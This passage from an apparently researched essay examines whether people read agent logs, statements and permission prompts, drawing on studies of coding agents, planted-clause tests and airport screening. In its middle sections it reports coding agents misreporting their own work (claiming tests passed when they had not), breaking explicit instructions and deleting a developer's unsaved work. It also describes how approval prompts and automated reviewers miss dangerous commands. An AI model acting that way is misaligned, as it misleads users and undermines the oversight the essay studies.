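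They measured the change in four ways. One is cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears in two texts. The researcher lists every word that appears in either text and counts its uses in each, giving two rows of numbers, *a* and *b*. The similarity is

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two rows, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Texts with no words in common score 0, and identical texts score 1.

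As an example, Cohen and colleagues compare "We expect demand to increase" with "We expect worldwide demand to increase". The sentences share five words, and their word vectors have lengths √5 and √6, so the similarity is 5 / (√5 × √6), or about 0.91. "We expect weakness in sales" shares only two words with the first sentence and scores 0.40. The method does not require judging whether a change is good or bad news. A separate analysis of tone found that 86% of the changes were negative.

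Each month, Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by how much their latest report had changed from the same report a year earlier. Their imaginary portfolio bought the companies with the fewest changes and bet against those with the most. Companies entered it only in the month after they published their reports, so a real investor could have made the same trades. The portfolio earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percentage points a month more than standard measures of risk would predict, or up to 7% a year. When they looked only at changes to the section on business risks, the gain reached 1.88 points a month.

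The inference that investors missed the changes is based on when prices moved. If investors had noticed and understood the changes, prices should have moved when the reports came out. On average, prices did not move then but over the following months, as news or earnings announcements revealed what could have been partly inferred from the changes.

Baxter, a maker of medical products, is an example of this sequence. In its report of 23 February 2010, it mentioned the US drug and device regulator 71% more often than in the previous year's report, and its Colleague infusion pump 182% more often. It also warned of "substantial additional charges" related to the pump, having warned the year before of possible "additional charges". The share price did not react. In late April the *New York Times* reported that the regulator was tightening its rules on such pumps, and in early May that Baxter was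 recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

In one respect, this is stronger evidence than the download counts. A few well-funded investors can move a share price, so an unchanged price suggests that even the professionals had not acted on the new wording. They may still have opened the report and read the sentence about charges without seeing its importance.

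Cohen and colleagues therefore returned to the EDGAR logs to find people who had downloaded both the new report and the previous year's. When a larger share of investors had downloaded both, the price reacted more on publication and the later effect was weaker. Companies whose investors compare reports may differ in other ways, and downloading both reports does not prove that anyone compared them. But the result is hard to explain unless attention played some part.

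They also suggest that investors missed the changes because the text gives only the current version, while financial tables usually print last year's figures next to this year's. Investors did better when the text included the comparison, with phrases such as "compared to last year". An agent's log can also leave out what a reader needs for comparison, as the Lisbon log did with the original request.

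### Subscriptions that people forget to cancel

A card statement is more like an agent's log than a contract or an annual report is. It lists dated payments made in one person's name, and the reader can usually do something about an unwanted one. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used records from a large American payment card network to find out whether people act on unwanted charges. They could not see who opened a statement, so they looked at what happened when cards expired or were lost or stolen.

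A subscription normally renews unless the customer cancels. After a card is replaced, the seller typically needs the new details before it can charge again, so the subscription ends if the customer does nothing. If every subscriber checked each monthly charge and cancelled what they no longer wanted, a new card would make little difference, because everyone still paying would want to continue. A jump in cancellations after cards are replaced implies that some people had been paying for a service they would not choose to renew.

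Einav and colleagues followed 635,021 subscriptions to ten large services, in areas such as entertainment, home security and newspapers. The services lost 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement.

Spending on the replaced cards recovered almost completely within two months, and the number of grocery purchases was the same afterwards as before, so few people seem to have moved their subscriptions to another card. Some of the cancellations were probably accidental, since about a fifth of all the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back during the study.

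To estimate how much sellers earned from inattention, Einav and colleagues built a model in which a subscriber has a probability λ of paying attention each month and, when they do, cancels if the service is worth less to them than its price. The model assumes that everyone pays attention in the month after a card replacement. The best-fitting value of λ averaged 0.18 across the services and ranged from 0.04 to 0.50. At 0.18, a subscriber has about a 30% chance of going six months without deciding whether to continue (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30). The model implies that inattention raised the sellers' revenue from these subscribers by 87% on average.

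A second model, in which subscribers notice every charge but put off cancelling because it is a nuisance, fits the data almost as well and gives extra revenue of 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the more important cause, but call the evidence circumstantial. Strulov-Shlain observes in *Discussion*, a comment on the paper, that the right remedy depends on why people do not cancel.

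The same uncertainty would affect payment data about agents. A user who reads the log, sees an unwanted booking and is put off by the hotel's cancellation process produces the same payment records as a user who never looked. Payment data can show that a mistake went uncorrected, but not whether the user missed it or saw it and didn't act.

Einav and colleagues also used the models to estimate what would happen if sellers had to ask subscribers for an active decision every six months. The extra revenue would fall by 45% in the inattention model and 48% in the other. The effect is similar in both because it does not depend on anyone reading a statement. For an agent, the equivalent would be a weekly grocery order that lapses unless the user renews it. The estimates take the existing subscribers as given, but such a rule might change how people sign up or what sellers charge.

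### What a reminder does to overdraft fees

Banks charge overdraft fees when customers spend more than their account balance, so customers who keep track of the balance can often avoid them. *Limited and Varying Consumer Attention* (Stango and Zinman, 2014) studied people who had agreed to share their account records and also answered market research surveys. Some of the surveys happened to include questions about overdrafts.

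People who had answered survey questions about overdrafts were less likely to pay an overdraft fee in the same month. Answering several of these surveys reduced fees for up to two years. Because the questions did not change anyone's bank balance, Stango and Zinman infer that they worked by reminding people of the fees. Customers already watching their accounts closely would have had little reason to change their behaviour.

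The way people avoided the fees supports this reading. They made fewer debit card payments and cancelled automatic withdrawals, which they could have done earlier if they had been thinking about the risk. They did not keep more money in their accounts.

The study cannot show whether the reminded customers opened their statements more often or just spent more cautiously. The participants also chose which surveys to complete, so the comparison is weaker than one in which researchers assign the questions at random. Still, the study is useful evidence that some losses come from a lapse of attention that a brief prompt can correct. Because the surveys were only occasional, it is unclear whether a daily prompt would keep working.

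### Records made for the person they concern

Some institutions keep records specifically so that people can check what others have done in their name or with their data. These records are the closest in purpose to an agent's log, but they vary greatly in how much they reveal.

American patients can ask a hospital, doctor or insurer for a list of the outside parties that received their health information in the past six years. The federal privacy rule exempts disclosures for treatment, payment and the organisation's own operations, so the list omits most routine disclosures. It also omits staff who open a file internally, so a patient couldn't use it to check whether a neighbour who works at the hospital had looked at their file. In 2011 the US health department proposed a fuller "access report" naming everyone who had opened a patient's electronic record, but it had not adopted the proposal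 by 2018, when it asked for new comments.

Patients have to request the list, and the organisation has up to 60 days to answer. A low number of requests would therefore be weak evidence that patients don't care who sees their data. They may not know that they can ask, or may know that the list omits what they most want to know.

Estonia's data tracker removes several of these obstacles. Residents can sign in to the state's online portal and see which public bodies have looked at their data, when and for what purpose, in the government databases connected to the tracker, without asking anyone to compile the record. They still have to judge whether each entry is proper, and a count of sign-ins could not show whether they had judged correctly.

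The tracker may also do some good even if few people read it. An official tempted to look up a former partner cannot know whether that person checks it, and the risk of being caught may be enough to deter the official. An agent's log offers less protection against honest mistakes, because they don't involve an intention to hide anything. The agent in Lisbon, for example, did not intend to conceal its choice of the Saver rate.

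Medicare, the US public health insurer for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, sends patients a summary notice of the services that doctors and other providers have billed in their name. The notice gives dates and amounts, and patients are meant to report anything they did not receive. Unlike the insurer, they know whether they saw that doctor on that day.

But Medicare bears most of the cost of a false bill, so L in the break-even rule is small for the patient who does the reading, even when it is large for the public. Employees who use an agent to spend their employer's money are in a similar position, because reading the log takes their time and mainly saves the company money. Some entries are also hard to verify. A patient who has had an operation may not know which blood tests the laboratory ran.

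There is no record of whether anyone opens a notice sent by post. Reports of suspicious bills come only from patients who read the notice, spot a problem and get in touch. If a patient reports nothing, the bills may all have been correct, or the patient may never have opened the notice.

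## Usage data from people working with coding agents

Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and their sessions provide more direct data than licences or card statements. A coding agent reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. The surrounding software can count every approval, refusal and interruption. Anthropic has published detailed counts for its agent, Claude Code, and academic researchers have analysed thousands of sessions that programmers chose to make public.

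### What a 97% approval rate can show

Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and warned of approval fatigue, in which users get into the habit of approving prompts without reading them after seeing many harmless ones.

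A high approval rate alone does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 5 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only those five approves 99.5%, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. The rate depends mainly on how many prompts deserve a refusal, and Anthropic accepts that most are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because a better agent would raise the rate too.

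To measure the detection rate, researchers need to know which prompts users should have refused. They can plant a dangerous command, as Anthropic did in an experiment where most of the 1,053 paid testers approved it. For a rougher indication from real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly asked for. Flagged sessions are not typical, and an AI model graded the harm, but the figure suggests that manual approval lets some serious mistakes through.

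Users treated plans very differently. Claude Code can describe what it intends to do and wait for approval before starting, and users rejected 39% of these plans, so they do not approve everything they are shown. The break-even rule may explain the difference. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, and reading it can prevent a whole task from being done the wrong way, whereas a permission prompt may be one of a hundred that day and show a command that takes effort to decipher.

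The comparison is imperfect because people who ask for a plan may already intend to review it, and many rejections are probably refinements or changes of mind. A plan also describes work that has not happened yet. The Lisbon agent's plan was correct, but a traveller who studied it would still have ended up with the Saver rate.

### Users who turned the prompts off

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had made a rule letting it run certain shell commands without asking for permission. Shell commands are typed instructions to the operating system that can list or delete files, for example.

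Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing every shell command and another 43% had one allowing programs such as Python, which let an agent do almost anything. If these are shares of all active users, as the total suggests, nearly everyone who made a rule made a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

In addition, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That includes people who did so only once, so it is a poor measure of habits. The share of interactive sessions that started with the prompts off, 25%, is a better guide to everyday use.

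These settings also affect the 97% approval rate. People who have turned the prompts off add nothing to the count, so the rate comes disproportionately from people who left them on. They may be more cautious than the average user, or just newer. Cat Wu, who leads product work on Claude Code, told the software developer Simon Willison that in the agent's early days she read every prompt "extremely carefully" and often refused.

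Turning off approval prompts can be reasonable. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit because they keep earlier versions of their files, so they lose little by letting the agent finish and then checking the result. The risk is greater when a command affects something outside the project, such as a customer database.

In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated reviewer checks each action in place of the user. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, though some engineers interviewed for it still check each step when they work on live systems. The approval figures therefore describe a way of working that is becoming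 less common. Users who no longer see prompts have to watch the trace or review the work afterwards if they want to check it themselves.

### Experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, is the main evidence against a lapse in oversight. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions.

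But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic divided sessions into turns, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

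Interruptions are the best usage evidence that people look at a trace while the agent works, because a user generally has to see a mistake in progress to stop it. The reasons people interrupt only partly support this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can often tell without reading the steps. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns, not counting corrections they make after it has finished.

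The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings steer newcomers towards approving each step. The most experienced group were also unusually heavy users. Because the comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, anyone with 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day.

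Users may also intervene less because they have less to correct. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Outside Claude Code, Anthropic studied actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier used to label the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. They suggest that people supervise agents less closely on long tasks, which have more steps to check.

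Anthropic sells the agent it is studying, and it has drawn different conclusions from the data at different times. In February it used the interruptions to argue that experienced users were actively monitoring the agent, and advised against rules requiring people to approve every action. In August it used the approval rate to argue that many users were approving actions by reflex, and that its automated reviewer was safer. Both claims can be true, since someone can ignore prompts and still watch the work. But both support giving agents more freedom, which benefits Anthropic commercially, so data from outside the company are especially useful.

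### What users correct

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had installed a tool that publishes their exchanges with coding agents alongside the resulting code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for newer users. Much more often, they waited for the agent to stop before objecting. About 46% of their prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

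Anthropic found that Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. But in the public sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, it paused to ask in only about 3% of turns, slightly less often than users interrupted. If those sessions are more typical, users cannot count on the agent to tell them when it needs supervision.

In the 41% of sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code that users saved, they objected about as often. Their frequent objections show that they were paying some attention, but they still missed security flaws. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the code from these sessions, compared with 0.12 where people had written all the code themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, so inattention may not explain the whole gap.

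Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked more closely at the objections. Their 20,574 sessions include 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies partly overlap. They used an AI model to find places where the agent departed from what a developer had asked for or wanted, and kept only those where the developer objected. This produced 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

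In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 23%, it had misreported its own work, for example by saying that a feature was ready or that tests had passed when the developer's next message showed otherwise. Developers objected less often over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of their objections. These cases are a reason not to rely on the agent's closing report. They also suggest that developers can catch errors without opening a log, for example by trying a new button and seeing that nothing happens, but Tang and colleagues did not count how developers discovered each problem.

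The conversation showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes (9%). In 91% of these resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in about 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the safety of these agents currently depends on developers' oversight.

The 91% is weaker support for that conclusion than it appears. The data include an episode only if a developer objected, so they leave out mistakes the agent fixed before the developer commented, problems developers fixed without commenting, and problems they never noticed.

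Most of the recorded problems only wasted developers' time and reduced their trust. About 9% damaged the code or another system, and only 11 of the 16,118 episodes left damage that was hard to reverse. In one case, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. Developers' corrections may have prevented worse damage, and the count excludes harm that surfaced after the conversation ended.

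### Reviewing more code than before

Programmers also review one another's finished work. They submit each set of changes as a "pull request", which a colleague normally checks before it joins the shared code. This resembles post hoc review of an agent's output, except that it is part of the reviewer's job.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. The study used company records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and for the company as a whole it fell slightly.

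Review changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. By these figures, people commented on roughly two thirds more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment, so the falling shares do not mean that reviewers worked less. Some of those who approved without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say.

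The steady rate of reversals is somewhat reassuring, because the company should have had to reverse more changes if people had been letting through many that quickly broke the product. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the errors, or perhaps many of the human reviews had never been necessary. But slow or hidden defects may not affect the rate, since someone has to notice a fault before reversing the change. He and his colleagues accept that the measure misses many defects, and find only that quality did not drop suddenly.

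They also found no sign that reviewers neglected AI-written code in particular. Among changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, those with an AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

Public projects show a similar decline in comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers, with code on GitHub, a website for sharing software. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on pull requests written with AI and to 46% on the rest. AI-assisted changes were also less likely to get a human review, typically by about eight percentage points. The decline in comments on both kinds of code suggests that reviewers are short of time as well as less thorough with AI's work.

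### No published count of opened logs

None of these figures measures how often people open an agent's activity log or expand its trace, and no company or researcher appears to have published one that does. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews earlier research on how people engage with agents' traces and cites laboratory studies and interviews, but no usage counts.

The closest thing to a public statement on whether users read agent logs is a Hacker News comment by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny. He wrote that the interface now hid the agent's reasoning "since most people don't look at it", but gave no figure. Users who skip the reasoning, which is only one part of a trace, may still follow the list of actions.

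Some users did follow the list of files Claude Code was reading. When Claude Code began to hide the file names, one user replied to bcherny that seeing them had often helped in deciding when to interrupt and supply more context. One complaint isn't enough to establish how common this was, but it illustrates how a default setting can hide information that people use to decide when to interrupt. Hiding the names also complicates any future count of how many people read them, because people open a hidden list less often than they glance at a visible one.

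Even an accurate count of how often programmers read logs may not apply to other users. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, and the people in the public datasets volunteered to share their sessions. They have more practice and technical knowledge than most people who ask an agent to book a hotel, so they should be better at reading a log. They may also need the log less. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before they release it. Someone whose agent books a non-refundable hotel room has no similar test.

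## Tests with planted clauses and dangerous commands

Tests with planted items can measure how often people notice them, whereas Claude Code's 97% approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands users miss. Researchers have run such tests with contracts, permission prompts, manipulative websites and X-ray images of airport baggage.

### A firstborn child as payment

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 undergraduates to join an invented social network called NameDrop. They adapted its policies from LinkedIn's and added two clauses to the terms of service. One let NameDrop share users' data with the US National Security Agency and employers. The other required users to hand over their firstborn child as payment.

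A "quick join" button let participants skip the privacy policy, and 74% used it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds (76 in a later paper by the same researchers) on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Participants couldn't skip the terms of service page, and they spent an average of 51 seconds there. The median was 14 seconds, enough to read about 60 words. 93% accepted the terms, and 98% missed the planted clauses.

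Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the test with 500 Americans aged 50 and over in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*. They replaced the clause about the child with one that required users to give up a kidney within six months at their own expense. They also moved the NSA clause to the privacy policy and added one there that let NameDrop switch on a user's camera and microphone without notice.

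This version helps separate opening a document from noticing what is in it. Only 112 people opened the privacy policy, and one person mentioned the camera and nobody mentioned the NSA. All 500 had the terms on their screen, and four mentioned the kidney. Spending longer on the page helped little. At least 33 of the 37 people who stayed for five minutes or more said nothing about the kidney, though five minutes is too short to read 4,741 words.

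These counts probably understate how many people noticed the clause. The researchers asked participants to describe any concerns in their own words, so anyone who saw the clause but took it for a joke, or didn't type an answer, was counted as having missed it. Counting everyone who refused the terms gives a higher figure of 83 people (17%), but they spent about as long on the page as those who accepted, and most gave no sign of having seen the clause.

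Participants also had little to lose. They believed they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, and no court would enforce a claim on a kidney. The clause is easy to recognise because it is absurd, but that also gives people a reason to ignore it.

Participants in the same survey said they had spent, on average, more than 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they signed up. Those who opened NameDrop's policy spent 70 seconds on it. The two services differ, and people may have forgotten a sign-up from years before, but the gap is a reason to distrust what people say about their own reading.

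A detection rate near 1% is a poor guide to how often people would notice a problem in an agent's logs, because the clause took up only a few lines of a long legal text that participants had no reason to open. Permission prompts are a fairer test of whether people notice such problems.

### One dangerous command per session

For the experiment behind its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 developers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment that existed only for the study. The developers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the developer's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm. Anthropic also had its automated reviewer assess the same commands.

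| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

(Anthropic published the 143, 937, 800 and 6. The other figures follow by subtraction.)

Asking a person to approve every command the reviewer allowed would also have helped little, raising the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

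Testers were also less likely to refuse a dangerous command that came later in a session. They refused about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the command. If sessions had a time limit, testers who clicked without reading would have been more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, and their larger share of the later group would explain some of the decline.

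The overall rate of 13.6% may be low because the code did not belong to the testers and the environment was artificial. Some testers may have read the command, judged that it could do no damage there and approved it. If so, developers working on their own projects should do better. Knowing about the evaluation could have raised the rate by making testers more careful than usual, or lowered it by making them hurry through the prompts if they thought the vendor was grading their code.

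The comparison with the reviewer has a different weakness. The experiment measured only missed dangerous commands, so software that blocked every command would have scored 100% despite being useless. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier figures from Anthropic in which the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of safe actions in real use and missed 17% of dangerous ones. That miss rate is higher than the 11% in the experiment, perhaps because Anthropic had since improved the reviewer or because planted commands are easier to recognise.

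Anthropic used the result to justify making the reviewer the default. Its article does not list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was or whether the selection favored the reviewer, which Anthropic built to stop destructive and irreversible actions. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which gives some protection against biased scoring but none against biased test design. Willison found it believable that people approve prompts without thinking, but pointed out that the reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through.

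Even if the artificial setting had cut the detection rate to a third of its true value, developers would still approve about 59% of clearly dangerous commands. They would catch about 41%, close to the 39% of silent defects that programmers fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

### Approving an action and reading a log

A permission prompt is in some ways an easier test than a log, because a log reader has to find the bad line among many others with no signal that any line needs a decision. But a prompt interrupts someone who wants to get on with the work, whereas a person who opens a log has usually chosen to check something.

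People who carefully review an agent's code can still be careless when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A low detection rate at approval prompts is therefore weak evidence about how well people check finished work. The developers were describing their own habits, but they had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

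Reviewing the code does not replace reading the log, however. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can read a file of passwords or delete data without leaving any trace in the code it hands over. A developer who approves without reading and then studies the code has checked for bugs but not for these actions. The activity log may be the only record of them. The survey did not ask about the log.

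The 13.6% figure should not be used as a detection rate for logs. The decline over a session may be more relevant, since someone reading their twentieth log has also just seen many harmless lines. To test this, researchers would have to plant errors at random positions in a series of logs.

### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment with tasks closer to ordinary errands. The team (not the one that counted developers' objections) built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked in the company's favour. They recruited 22 people, who did eight tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight. The participants didn't know what the study was about.

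Participants oversaw Operator by watching a recording of it at work, with its plan in one panel and the browser in another. They could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

Tang and colleagues write that participants avoided the manipulation more often in 14 of the 16 tasks when they oversaw the agent. Their own table shows an improvement in ten, no difference in four and a worse result in two. The five hardest designs were:

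| Manipulative design | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information in disguise | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

On the other eleven designs, at least 91% of overseers avoided the manipulation. But Operator had also avoided all eleven when the researchers tested it without an overseer, so the overseers probably deserve little of the credit. On the five designs in the table, Operator had stopped to ask the user what to do. On average, 54% of overseers avoided the manipulation in those five, compared with 33% of people working alone, which suggests a real benefit. Each percentage for an individual design comes from only about eleven people,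 so it is uncertain.

Participants often ended a task because something about the agent's behaviour seemed wrong, for example when it accepted terms without scrolling through them. They could therefore avoid a trap without noticing the manipulation. They reported no awareness of manipulation in 59% of cases when they worked alone and 66% when they oversaw the agent. If the researchers had recorded only the outcome, they would have concluded that overseers were more alert.

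The interviews suggest why overseers noticed less. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and eight said they switched back and forth between the two panels and often missed actions as the screen changed.

A log would avoid the problem of speed, because its lines stay still. But it could make the narrow focus worse, since it usually contains only the option the agent chose. The Lisbon log, for example, doesn't show whether another hotel still had a room with free cancellation.

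### Fictitious weapons on airport screens

Airports have planted items in routine work for years. With threat image projection, software adds an old X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners know this happens, and they press a button when they suspect a prohibited item. The system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again without it. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

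The technique gives airports a running detection rate for each screener. It also makes targets more common, which should help because people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Airports typically add fictitious items to 1–4% of bags. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff based on their results.

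The largest evaluation, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), covered 728 screeners at one European airport who saw 1,199,838 fictitious items over four years. It compared their detection rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. A screener whose detection rate for fictitious items was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

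Screeners' results on the fictitious items overstated how well they would do with real ones. They found 79% of the real items in the covert tests, but a higher share of the fictitious ones, reaching about 90% in the later years. Some fictitious items are too easy to spot. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of the images, and about a third looked unrealistic. A screener may also recognise an item from an earlier shift, because each type of machine draws on a library of about 1,000 images. A company that planted errors in agents' logs would likewise have to keep inventing new ones.

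It would also need many of them to tell a careful reviewer from a lucky one. Buser and colleagues measured this with reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability and not chance. If a test has reliability r, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

About 100 fictitious items gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. By the formula, reaching 0.9, which is suitable for decisions about someone's job, would take about 386 items. If an employee reads twenty agent logs a day and the company plants an error in 3% of them, it would take about 167 working days to reach even 100 planted errors. Anthropic gave each tester a single command, which was enough to estimate the group's average but not to identify which testers were careful.

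It is harder to establish whether the fictitious items keep screeners attentive, because the airport had no comparison group working without them. On the available evidence, trained screeners hold their attention fairly well. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study in which screeners worked for up to an hour at a time. Their detection rate fell with time only when they had to examine many images per minute. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes similar results from another study, in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

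Anthropic's testers seem to have declined much more steeply, from 17% to 5%. Screeners have training and a job to protect, and they get feedback on every fictitious item. Screeners at the airport in the large evaluation saw a fictitious item in about one of every 35 bags, while a tester saw one dangerous command in the whole session. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and a private user reviewing an agent is more like the tester in nearly all these respects.

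Planted items can also lead screeners to dismiss real threats. If nearly every threat they see is fictitious, they may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that the suspicious item was not planted. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend continuing covert tests with real objects. Someone who reviews agent logs with planted errors could similarly start to assume that a strange payment is probably another test.

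The results are reliable only if the organisation collects them properly. In 2016 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that some American airports had failed to submit their screeners' results over six years. The airport security agency had also found that the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable. According to GAO, the agency issued new procedures for collecting the projection data later that year. A company that plants errors to show that its staff oversee agents properly would have the same incentive to report good results.

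### Errors that do not look like errors

A test with planted items measures how often people notice that kind of item. A gun has a recognisable shape, and Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous, but many harmful actions by agents look routine. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the same standard command in two projects, but it is harmful in only one of them, because the command runs instructions stored in the project. The prompt does not show those instructions, so a developer could read all of it and still have no grounds for refusing.

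*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests that this happens in practice. It covers 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not make the effect on the files clear. The detection rate for clearly dangerous commands overstates how often people would catch actions like these, even if the artificial setting made it understate how often they would catch obvious ones.

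The Saver rate in Lisbon is another error that looks routine. Researchers could test whether readers notice such errors by planting a line that breaks one of the user's conditions while leaving the price plausible and the task complete. They would have to show the original request to only some readers to see how much it helps. They would also need many correct logs for each faulty one, or readers would be more alert than they are at home.

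*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, measured an agent's influence over decisions that have no single right answer, which tests with planted errors cannot do. The researchers gave 50 professional analysts a coding agent and a policy question. For each of four choices about the analysis, they tossed a coin to decide which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

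Afterwards they remembered most of their choices correctly, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Even a reader who checked every line of a complete activity log of such a session might find no errors.

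## How breaches and frauds came to light

An inquiry into a breach or a fraud begins after the harm has come to light, so investigators can check whether a log had recorded it and whether anyone discovered it by reading that log. In a test with planted errors, by contrast, the researchers know about the error from the start and wait to see whether a reader notices it.

### Evidence that victims already had

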